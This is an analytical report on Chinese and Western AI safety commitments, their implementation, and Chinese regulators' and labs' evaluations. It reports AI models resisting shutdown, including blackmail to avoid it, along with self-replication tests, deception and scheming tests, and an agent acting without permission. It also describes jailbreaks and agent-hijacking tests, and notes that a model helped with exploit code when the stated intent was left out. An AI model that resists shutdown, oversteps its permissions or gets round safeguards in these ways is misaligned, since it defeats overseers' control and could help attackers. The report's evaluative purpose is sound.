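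The first five commitments did not change, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The sixth became broader. Companies now promise to prevent safety risks in frontier fields as well as study them, and to pay more attention to the possible abuse of AI in high-risk situations. Concordia AI notes that the drafters removed the references to agents and embodied AI and did not define the frontier risks they meant.

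The new version drops the phrase "uncontrollable elements" from the same passage. Its new sixth commitment is about people abusing AI, and none of the other six mentions AI that escapes control. At the session, Yu likewise warned that AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Elmgren and colleagues write that the new version puts marginally more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. That is fair for misuse, but the companies' pledge became weaker on loss of control.

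The old phrase was vague, and dropping it had no consequences for the signatories. TC260 added its principle on preventing loss of control to Framework 2.0 only seven weeks later, so the change doesn't show that Chinese experts had stopped worrying about control. But it does make "expanded commitments" a misleading summary for anyone interested in runaway AI.

The seventh commitment is new. In it, companies promise to join international discussions of AI safety and share experience in identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They also promise to teach the public about AI and help narrow gaps in access to AI between countries and between people. These last two aims have more to do with China's diplomacy towards developing countries than with frontier risk.

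The drafters clearly had foreign readers in mind, because in the English version they call such pledges critical for gaining the trust of the international community, while the Chinese sentence refers only to the trust of society. According to the state-run China Daily, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mentions the 17 companies' voluntary commitments.

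A new website from CAICT and the AIIA listed five more signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecom equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. They brought the total to 22, though it is disputed whether DeepSeek and some other original signatories also backed the new version. None of the five is known for building frontier models, so adding them does little to extend the pledge to the developers whose models could cause very large harm.

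### The two sets of promises compared

| | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Each company defines when a severe risk is intolerable | "Realistic" risk baselines, with no definition |
| Halting | No development or deployment if the risk stays above the threshold | No promise |
| Testing | Before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training; by insiders and outsiders | Before each release or update; outsiders not mentioned |
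| Transparency | Published safety framework, due by February 2025 | Disclosure of safety measures, capabilities and limits; no deadline |
| Data security | Protection of unreleased model weights | Protection of training data, user data and business secrets |
| Open models | Not mentioned | "Appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases |
| Agents | Not mentioned | Research on their risks, until the 2025 revision dropped the reference |

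Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model can copy itself to a rented server without permission. If the company has signed the Seoul commitments, it should already have stated publicly whether it would accept a model that can do this. If it said it would not, it must find safeguards that work or stop developing or deploying the model. If it has signed only the AIIA commitments, it should have a team and a process for handling the problem, and it should tell the public about the risk. It could then release the model with a warning in the documentation and reasonably claim to have kept its commitments.

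A Seoul signatory that never listed self-replication among its intolerable risks could also go ahead, but outsiders could see the omission in the company's published framework and criticise it before anything went wrong.

The AIIA commitments are stronger than the Seoul ones in a few places. Their signatories promise much more about protecting data, and they promise "appropriate" safety measures for open models, though that word could mean almost anything and the AIIA drafters give no examples. The Seoul promise not to deploy a dangerous model would presumably cover an open release too, but the Seoul drafters did not address open releases directly.

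The commitments in the data security row also differ in purpose. The Seoul signatories protect a model's weights so that nobody can steal a dangerous model before its developer has made it safe. The AIIA signatories mainly protect their customers and their business. The AIIA commitments don't mention weights, though stolen weights might count as a leaked business secret.

### Did the drafters copy Seoul?

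Singer argues that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the AIIA's. Both sets of companies promise to regulate themselves, test their models by red-teaming, be open about risks and do more research. Some of the wording is very similar. The Seoul signatories promise to report a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and the AIIA signatories its "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both groups want to use AI to address the great challenges facing the world or society. Elmgren and colleagues also write that the AIIA text closely mirrors Seoul's.

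He is probably right about the inspiration, but he overstates the resemblance. He says that companies promise in both texts to use red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the AIIA text does not mention severe threats in its commitment on testing or anywhere else. The shared phrases are also common in voluntary AI pledges, so the Chinese drafters could have found some of them elsewhere. Most of what the two texts share comes from the Seoul preamble, which lists good practices that many companies already followed. The AIIA text adopts little of the system of thresholds that comes after the preamble.

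Singer suggests that the red lines may be missing because of the government's economic goals. Beijing wants AI to strengthen the economy, and after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, it was eager to show that it would not regulate AI too heavily. Red lines might have looked too restrictive. Singer cites no drafter who confirms this explanation.

A simpler explanation is that the drafters may have left out thresholds for catastrophic risk because the text was for the whole industry, not because anyone objected to them. The seventeen signatories include a facial-recognition company and two telecom operators, and such thresholds would mean little to most signatories. But the drafters included a special provision for large models in the commitment on testing, and they could have done the same for thresholds. I therefore give Singer's explanation somewhat more weight, though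 it is still a guess.

Ignorance is the least likely reason that the commitments lack thresholds. CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments. According to Concordia AI, it referred them to two of the best-known frontier safety frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. Elmgren and colleagues report that CnAISDA's founding document, from February 2025, contains a passage on "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. CnAISDA's members still left thresholds out of the revised commitments five months later.

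Singer also says that China often launches a project of its own shortly before joining an international effort, so that the idea has Chinese roots and is easier to defend at home. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement of the first AI summit in November 2023. On this view, the AIIA commitments might have prepared Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments.

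He published this on 28 January 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul list ten days later, which initially seemed to support the prediction, but the list has not grown since. The other fourteen original AIIA signatories have so far signed the domestic pledge instead of the international one.

### The pledge of 2019 and what came after it

Like TC260's frameworks, a voluntary pledge can later contribute to binding rules. Singer writes that in 2019 and 2020 the AIIA's working groups, led by CAICT officials, made recommendations and drew up a pledge on self-discipline in the AI industry. He says this work became the foundation for China's binding rules on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see in an app.

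The alliance, founded in 2017, had released a draft of the pledge on 31 May 2019 and invited comments for a month, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). The full draft, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), has 18 short articles, mostly on general principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. For example, signatories would make their systems' decisions explainable and test their algorithms for discrimination. The draft doesn't mention recommendation algorithms or deepfakes by name, so if the AIIA's work shaped the later rules, it probably did so through these general principles and the separate recommendations.

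The draft also has an article on control, under which companies would make sure that people can supervise an AI system and that it can be "promptly taken over by humans", to avoid harm from "loss of system control". This is a clearer promise than the 2024 one on "uncontrollable elements", which commits companies only to research. But the draft predates ChatGPT by more than three years, and the drafters were most likely thinking of machines such as driverless cars, where a person has to take over when the software fails. Chinese industry groups have long used the language of control, so its appearance in a pledge is weak evidence of a new concern about frontier models.

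The precedent is more encouraging for rules on content than for rules on control. The binding rules that Singer mentions cover what people see online. Comparable official requirements on human takeover came only with the joint policy on AI agents in May 2026, seven years after the draft pledge, and that policy responded to a technology that hardly existed in 2019. The Standard reports that it requires developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour by agents, and to recover from it.

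The newest pledges are also about agents. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact, involving companies including Baidu, on protecting personal information when people use AI agents, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). On 4 November, CAICT and companies including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi launched a broader convention on developing agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that it has 20 founding organisations and eight measures.

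About half of these measures promote the use of agents, such as by making different companies' agents work together or bringing them into factories faster. The rest concern trust, cybersecurity, internal oversight and user protection. ChinaTechNews' summary includes no thresholds, no promise to halt, and no measure that specifically addresses an agent escaping human control.

This time the state had also started on binding rules before the companies made their pledge. It was already working on a mandatory national standard for agent safety in September, two months before the November convention. The companies that signed may simply have been preparing for requirements they expected to face anyway.

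## Have the companies done what they promised?

None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments appears to have published the safety framework it promised. It is harder to tell whether companies have kept the AIIA commitments, because they promised little that outsiders can check and have disclosed little about what they did. Western signatories have published far more, but four of the leading ones have weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

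### The three missing frameworks

The evidence is strongest for Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), whose framework was due by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, lists Z.ai as a Seoul signatory with no published framework as of 3 June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

Z.ai could reply that its models trail the frontier and so fall outside the commitments. This reply has some support. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the overall capabilities of Z.ai's June 2026 model were on a par with those of an OpenAI model from December 2025. But six months is a short lag, and CAISI thinks GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out.

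Other companies behind the frontier have published frameworks anyway. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, keeps a list of companies with published frameworks. In December 2025, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve, including the Korean internet company Naver and the Canadian start-up Cohere, neither of which is among the nine developers in the index.

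Z.ai does not seem to lack money or interest either. It listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and by July its shares were worth about $65 billion. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight companies in the index signed it. Publishing a safety framework would have been a much smaller step than supporting such a ban, and Z.ai had already promised to publish one.

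The index's reviewers offer a possible explanation when they criticise Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving frontier risk to government guidance, which one reviewer calls "complete passivity". If Z.ai sees safety mainly as following Chinese rules, it has little reason to write a framework that those rules don't require. The reviewers also credit Z.ai with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models it uses internally, so it may have rules that it has not published. Unpublished rules would be better than none, but they would not fulfil the promise to publish that Z.ai made in Seoul.

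The evidence on MiniMax and 01.AI is older. METR's list includes no Chinese companies, which is consistent with what Elmgren and colleagues concluded two months earlier, that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. The index does not grade MiniMax or 01.AI, so it provides no evidence about them for 2026, and either may have published something since METR's count.

### Forty-three common practices

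The main public record for the AIIA commitments is a CAICT website that lists the signatories and summarises 43 common practices for carrying out the original six commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries relatively generic and lacking detail about what individual companies do.

The website shows that CAICT followed up on the pledge and that companies answered, which is more than happens with many voluntary pledges. But readers can't learn from a list of common practices whether Tencent, for example, red-teamed its latest model before releasing it, or what Tencent found.

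CAICT also planned to test whether companies were carrying out the commitments. In its announcement, reprinted in Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), it promised further work with the signatories on disclosure, testing and verification. At least one signatory, Z.ai, has worked with CAICT to evaluate its models for "general safety issues", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). That phrase could cover anything from insulting language to help with nerve agents, and the AIIA commitments do not require companies to be more specific.

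### Was DeepSeek absent from the second round?

Elmgren and colleagues also wrote that some key companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments, the July 2025 revision. If DeepSeek had dropped out, one of China's best-known developers was party to neither the AIIA's commitments nor Seoul's.

A reader commented below the article that it was highly misleading. The reader said the "second round" was only the AIIA's plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments, and linked to CAICT's website.

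CAICT's announcement supports part of this objection. It names only research institutions as partners in releasing the new version and does not mention any company signing it. But calling the new version a work plan goes too far, because it consists of commitments, most of them identical to the old ones.

Concordia AI describes the five new signatories on CAICT's website as joining the original group, which includes DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute also lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as signatories of the July 2025 version, though it may have assumed that the original signatories still counted.

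DeepSeek therefore probably did not withdraw. Elmgren and colleagues may have had a particular event or list of names in mind, but they do not say which. It is less clear whether DeepSeek agreed to the new wording, since CAICT may have carried over the old signatories without asking them to sign again. In that case, DeepSeek's name on the website is little evidence of what it thinks of the changes.

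### What the companies report about their own models

A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities usually describes the tests in a report published with it. The Future of Life Institute compared these reports for the nine companies' flagship models. For DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, it found no mention of tests for biological, chemical or cyber risks. Z.ai's report on GLM-5 has no details of any biological or chemical tests.

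The GLM-5 report contains one relevant number, a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security holes in real open-source software. A company could use such a score to judge how much its model would help a hacker, but the institute says Z.ai did not use it to assess risk. CAISI reports that Z.ai published no cyber results for the later GLM-5.2.

The index's reviewers praise Alibaba for being more open than its peers about its models' "misalignment propensity", or tendency to act against their developers' intentions. They also credit the company with properly handling an incident in which one of its systems acted as an agent without permission. Both points are closer to the loss-of-control risks on TC260's list than anything the reviewers report about Z.ai or DeepSeek.

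None of this proves that the three companies skipped the tests. In the AIIA commitments, they promised to red-team their models before release but did not promise to publish the results, so a company could keep its promise without outsiders knowing. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Seoul commitments, so they cannot have broken them. The gap is harder to excuse for Z.ai, which signed them and thereby promised to assess severe risks and be open about how it does so.

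State-backed researchers in China also run frontier-risk tests, but these do not fulfil a company's own promise. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports tests done for Shanghai AI Lab.

### The index grades

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- and DeepSeek an F in its *AI Safety Index*. All three had scored higher in the previous edition, published in 2025.

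| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | No | No | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
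| DeepSeek | No | No | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | F (0.33) |

The institute's staff gather public documents and send each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using 37 indicators. The experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the overall grade is the average across the six areas.

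The institute has taken some care to be fair to Chinese companies. One of its seven experts is Zeng Yi, a leading figure in CnAISDA, and the institute gives all seven an explanation of China's AI rules. But a grade depends heavily on what a company chooses to publish, and the institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. This especially affects DeepSeek and Alibaba because, unlike Z.ai, they did not answer the questionnaire.

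The index is also a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises, because it covers many things they never promised. These include policies on whistleblowers and military use, and support for the open letter on superintelligence, which the institute itself organised. DeepSeek could therefore honour all its AIIA commitments and still get a failing grade. Changes in scores since December may partly reflect the two indicators and the new expert that the institute added. Alibaba's score fell by only 0.11, which is probably too little to mean anything.

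The grades for individual areas are more useful. All three Chinese companies got an F in both risk assessment and existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In current harms, which includes present models' safety benchmark results, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F. The Chinese companies seem to do better at limiting harm from today's products than at preparing for more dangerous models, which is roughly what one would expect given that China's binding AI rules mostly concern online content.

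The institute gave the Chinese companies some credit for safety frameworks because of the commitments they had signed. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and compared it with American and other Chinese models, so its findings don't depend on what the company disclosed.

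The results on misuse are mixed. The model refused most of the 30 clearly malicious requests CAISI sent it for help with cyberattacks, and it still refused most when the testers used public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, which had no openly malicious purpose. A hacker could therefore get a lot of help by leaving out the reason for a request.

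GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct, so the test does not show how much the model would help someone build a weapon.

GLM-5.2 did best against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent do something harmful. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, and none succeeded. When an automated system kept improving the attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them better than other open models but worse than the closed American ones.

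CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai may use on its own service, so the comparison is uneven in this respect. The test is still reasonable for an open model, because a criminal can download it and run it without those filters. With its safeguards removed, GLM-5.2 would be easier to misuse than these results suggest.

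CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results on agent security or safeguards. Yet GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well, which seems unlikely to be an accident, so Z.ai probably did safety work that it never reported. This is a good reason not to treat gaps in Chinese model reports as proof of neglect. The missing framework still matters, because without published thresholds nobody outside Z.ai can tell whether the company considers the model's help with attack code in these tests an acceptable risk, or whether it considered the question at all.

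### The same standard for Western companies

Companies outside China also failed to publish safety frameworks. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025, but in December METR found policies from only twelve. Three of the eight without one were Chinese, and the other five included Samsung and the French developer Mistral. Mistral still had no framework in June 2026, so it was as late as Z.ai.

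Even so, twelve of the seventeen non-Chinese signatories had published something, compared with none of the three Chinese ones. Three companies are too few to show that Chinese firms in general treat such promises more lightly, but the difference is notable.

The Seoul commitments also call for each policy to contain thresholds, conditions for halting development and conditions for halting deployment. METR found all three in only six policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon and xAI set conditions for halting deployment but not development, and Cohere's policy has none of the three. By this stricter standard, fourteen of the twenty signatories had fallen short.

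The Future of Life Institute reports that four of the remaining six companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model comes close to their red lines. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. OpenAI's current framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

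Companies may revise their policies, but the Seoul promise to halt makes no exception for what competitors do. A policy that lets a company continue because its rivals have done so is therefore hard to reconcile with that promise. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) takes the index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

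Western signatories still have a better record than Chinese ones, because their policies affect how they handle actual models. When Meta tested Muse Spark, it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it classed the model as high-risk under its own framework and added safeguards before releasing it. The companies agreed to this procedure in Seoul, and there is no public record of a Chinese signatory following it. Anthropic had also published its earlier policy, so critics could see that the new one was weaker.

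The testing behind these decisions has weaknesses too. According to the institute, almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing the model only after its staff had been using it widely for some time, which is too late if the danger is a model that misbehaves inside the company.

Some of the difference also comes from the law. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the EU's code of practice asks its signatories to define measurable levels of risk. The institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching American and European deadlines, so by then Western companies were no longer publishing entirely by choice. Chinese companies faced no comparable duty at home. The disclosure rules the NDRC announced in November 2026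 would bring them closer to one if they become law and cover the same risks.

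## What have Chinese regulators and state laboratories done about these risks?

Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market until it passes their tests, but they test mainly for unwanted content. Their first mandatory standard on the safety of AI agents was still a draft in September 2026. State-backed laboratories have done more about frontier risk by testing models for deception, self-replication and dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, although no developer has to act on the results.

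### Standards after the frameworks

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), TC260's January 2025 draft plan for implementing Framework 1.0 included standards on loss of control and on the use of AI for cyberattacks. The inclusion of loss of control is the most direct link between the framework's one sentence on runaway AI and the writing of rules. Listing a planned standard commits TC260 to little, but the drafters evidently thought loss of control was ready for one.

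Sheehan and Singer see the finished labelling standards from that plan as a sign that the frameworks lead to domestic standards. The sign is weaker than it seems, because China's 2022 rules on deepfakes already required conspicuous labels (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). The labelling standards might well have come without Framework 1.0. TC260 also has no earlier rule on loss of control to build on, so the speed of the labelling standards is little guide to how quickly it can write a standard on that risk.

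Loss of control is also harder to standardise. An inspector can check whether a video carries a label, but there is no comparable check for whether a model would resist being shut down. The problem extends beyond loss of control. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, acknowledges in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that Chinese industry has no agreed system of safety benchmarks, so different institutions' results are hard to compare.

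Regulators have made the most progress on AI agents, which companies already sell. But until regulators finish the mandatory standard on agents, a company that ignores TC260's advice on loss of control does not appear to break any binding standard.

Ten days after Framework 2.0, TC260 asked for help with a risk-grading standard, which is only the earliest stage of developing one. The request shows that TC260 wanted to make its risk grades usable, but it does not show how the standard would treat models that companies use only in-house.

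The industry ministry is also writing standards. In July 2025 its AI standards committee published a guide to the AI safety standards it plans for industry and telecommunications, according to CAICT. A developer may therefore end up with two sets of standards from different parts of the state, and its regulator may not enforce the set that covers frontier risk more fully.

Chinese regulators have moved faster on humanlike AI than on loss of control. CAICT reports that in January 2026 the CAC published draft rules for AI services that imitate people, such as virtual companions. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that the rules took effect on 15 July, about six months later. Standards on loss of control, by contrast, have been on TC260's list for nearly two years. This difference is consistent with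 the view that loss of control is a lower priority, but companion apps also already have users who may become emotionally dependent on them, which made the harm easier to see and the rules easier to write.

### What a company must do before release

The Interim Measures of 2023 require companies to register a chatbot or image generator with the government before offering it to the public in China. Concordia AI writes that the process resembles licensing. The company tests its model against a bank of questions, and regulators get access to the model before release to check the results. The provincial and national internet regulators must both approve. Companies registered 238 systems in 2024, bringing the total to 302.

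Few governments have this much power over a model before its release. But the test questions follow a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. Concordia AI says the document focuses on discrimination, commercial violations and content that violates "core socialist values". A model that is very good at breaking into computer systems could still pass the test.

The same document does mention "long-term risks", including deception and self-replication. TC260 had therefore named self-replication seven months before Framework 1.0, in a text that companies use to get their products approved. This makes it less likely that the framework's sentence was written mainly to impress foreigners. TC260 has mentioned the danger since then but has not made it part of the tests.

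Regulators could add some frontier risks to this process fairly easily, for example by asking a model for help with a nerve agent and checking whether it refuses. A list of questions would be less useful for testing for loss of control. To find out whether an AI agent would disable its shutdown script, testers have to give it a task and a computer and watch what it does. They would also have to do this before the company starts using the model internally, which happens before the registration process begins.

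The CAC regulates AI services after release partly through campaigns. In 2025 it ran one against the abuse of AI technology and another against problems with platforms' algorithms. CAICT describes registration, safety assessment and campaigns as the core of how China manages AI.

### Shanghai AI Lab's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. The document, which the lab wrote with Concordia AI, comes closest to a Chinese frontier safety framework. Concordia AI calls it the country's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models, but as a co-author it is not a neutral judge.

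The idea goes back to Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, who proposed a "45-degree law" at the same conference a year earlier. Under this law, an AI system's safety should keep up with its abilities, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Zhou also suggested yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits.

In the 2025 framework, these lines divide models into three zones. Developers may release a model in the green zone as usual, with continued monitoring. In the yellow zone, they need stronger safeguards and more control over who uses the model. If a model crosses a red line, they should suspend its development, deployment or both. The laboratory included thresholds and a provision for suspension, which the companies had left out of the AIIA commitments.

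According to Concordia AI, the framework covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that runs without human control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The laboratory published a technical report alongside it, with tests of 18 leading models from China and abroad. None crossed a red line. The results for six of the areas were:

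| Risk area | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | None crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most in the yellow zone |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow zone not ruled out for most |

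The researchers took a cautious approach in the last row, neither claiming that the models would help someone build a weapon nor treating weak evidence as proof of safety. They wanted a more detailed study of how an attacker might use a model before saying more.

Most of these models needed tighter control under the framework's standard because of how well they persuade people, but their developers had already released them. The laboratory has no authority over companies and offers the framework only as a guideline, so a yellow result has no consequences unless a developer chooses to act on it.

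The tests are still good evidence that Chinese state-backed researchers take these risks seriously, because running them took far more work than adding a sentence to a list of risks. Elmgren and colleagues call them a significant step forward, since Chinese laboratories had previously done little work on strategic deception or the spread of weapons knowledge. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, a program from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the risks and methods had become more similar to those in British and American tests. Elmgren and colleagues nonetheless consider China's work on evaluation much less mature than that of the United States and Britain.

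The results are from mid-2025 and are weak evidence about today's models. If a model could not cross the yellow line for cyberattacks then, its successor may be able to now. The laboratory has continued the work, and Liu and colleagues published a newer round of tests in 2026.

### What CAICT tests and what it reads

CAICT matters more for regulation than Shanghai AI Lab does because it belongs to the industry ministry and helps write standards. Its first AI safety benchmark, launched with the AIIA in April 2024, mostly covered content, data and ethics, but it included questions about AI "consciousness", such as whether a model showed hostility to humanity. Such questions are a poor test of loss of control because a model can give friendly answers and still misbehave while carrying out a task.

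In its January 2026 report, CAICT still listed this benchmark under content safety. The report's examples of testing for dangerous capabilities came from foreign organizations, namely OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and METR. The benchmark's new version, which covers deception and loss of control, came out a month later.

The report also shows that CAICT closely follows foreign research on loss of control. It cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. It also cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs to avoid shutdown. These may be among the unnamed "industry reports" that TC260 mentions in Framework 3.0. CAICT presents the experiments as evidence of a control problem that companies have to deal with, and recommends tests for models that only pretend to follow the rules.

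But the report is mainly a guide to making AI reliable enough for banks, hospitals and power companies. CAICT sees, and welcomes, a worldwide shift from broad concerns about AI to the safety problems that hinder its use in industry, a view that makes hallucination a more urgent problem than models copying themselves.

### The Fudan study of self-replication

One of the best-known Chinese safety studies is also about self-replication. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested AI systems built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The Llama system made a working, separate copy of itself in 50% of trials, and the Qwen system did so in 90%.

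The "red line" in the title refers to a limit that scientists had proposed. Concordia AI reports that leading Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on five things that AI systems should not do, including replicating autonomously. The Fudan study came out three months after Framework 1.0, so it cannot have been why TC260 included self-replication.

The result is less alarming than the title. The researchers told the systems to replicate and gave them the tools to do it, so they tested whether the systems could copy themselves, not whether they would try to on their own. The copies also ran on a machine the systems could already access. To escape its developer, an AI would have to get its weights out of a protected network, find and pay for a server elsewhere, and keep the copy running while people tried to remove it.

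Britain's AI Security Institute later tested these steps separately. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication. The models managed many steps but had trouble with others, such as passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. They were improving rapidly, however, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable.

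The Fudan study is better evidence about Chinese research than about the danger it tested for. A group at a leading public university chose to test for a frontier risk and published a worrying result about a Chinese company's model as well as an American one. Chinese institutions were also publishing more on frontier AI safety, with about 18 papers a month in 2024, up from seven in 2023, by Concordia AI's count. This doesn't mean that the government shares the researchers' concern, but the research was evidently acceptable enough to publish.

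### CnAISDA has famous members and no budget

Britain set up its AI Security Institute as a new government body with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA, its Chinese counterpart, had no staff or budget of its own in October 2025, and no website in Chinese, according to Elmgren and colleagues.

It does have well-connected members, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public voice. Yao told the World AI Conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".

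The government supports CnAISDA, though it is unclear how closely the two are connected. Huo Fupeng, who heads a research centre at the state planner, the NDRC, said in July 2025 that several institutions had founded the association with government support. According to Concordia AI, this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed it.

CnAISDA is a network, like the Canadian and French institutes, so its lack of a budget matters less than the comparison with Britain suggests. Members such as Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT test models with their own money and staff. Singer and colleagues say a network also spares the government from choosing among rival institutions. But they find few signs that CnAISDA, whose main job is to speak for China abroad, will test models itself or take on other domestic duties.

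The group's name seems to depend on the audience, since "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. One of its members, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection to AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suspect that it may be there to represent industry's interests.

In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", alongside measures on cybersecurity, biosecurity and natural disasters. CnAISDA does not supervise the most advanced models, though some observers had expected a Chinese institute that would. Elmgren and colleagues would see a larger domestic role for CnAISDA as stronger evidence that the leadership is worried.

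### From the World AI Conference to a law

The leadership has given the subject more attention since then. Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in 2024 and 2025, and no official of his rank had attended before. The 2025 conference was the first with a main session devoted to AI safety. In 2026 Xi Jinping spoke there about existential risk.

Xi's call for risk-monitoring systems, however, largely repeated an earlier one. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI, and according to Singer and colleagues, the official summary called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Xi asked for much the same thing fifteen months later, so many of these systems probably still did not exist.

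Xi's call for new laws may turn out to be more important. In May 2024 the State Council listed an AI law as "under preparation", but two months later an official of the legislature signalled that China would proceed slowly and rely on existing rules where it could. In November 2026, however, the NDRC promised faster legislation and a duty to disclose safety incidents. The announcement came less than four months after Xi's speech, which suggests that the speech had some effect on the bureaucracy. How much these measures will do about frontier risk depends on what the law counts as an incident.

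The conference's organisers also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025, but its proposals have led to less. The plan recommends shared platforms for safety testing and a worldwide system for exchanging information about threats. Concordia AI points out that the central government did not issue the plan, and that nobody was publicly put in charge of carrying it out.

### Talks with the United States

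Chinese diplomats once showed less interest in runaway AI than the country's standards experts did. In May 2024, Chinese and American officials met in Switzerland for their governments' first formal talks on AI risk. The Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls, according to four participants cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Four months later, the Chinese standards committee TC260 raised the same concern about runaway AI in its Framework 1.0.

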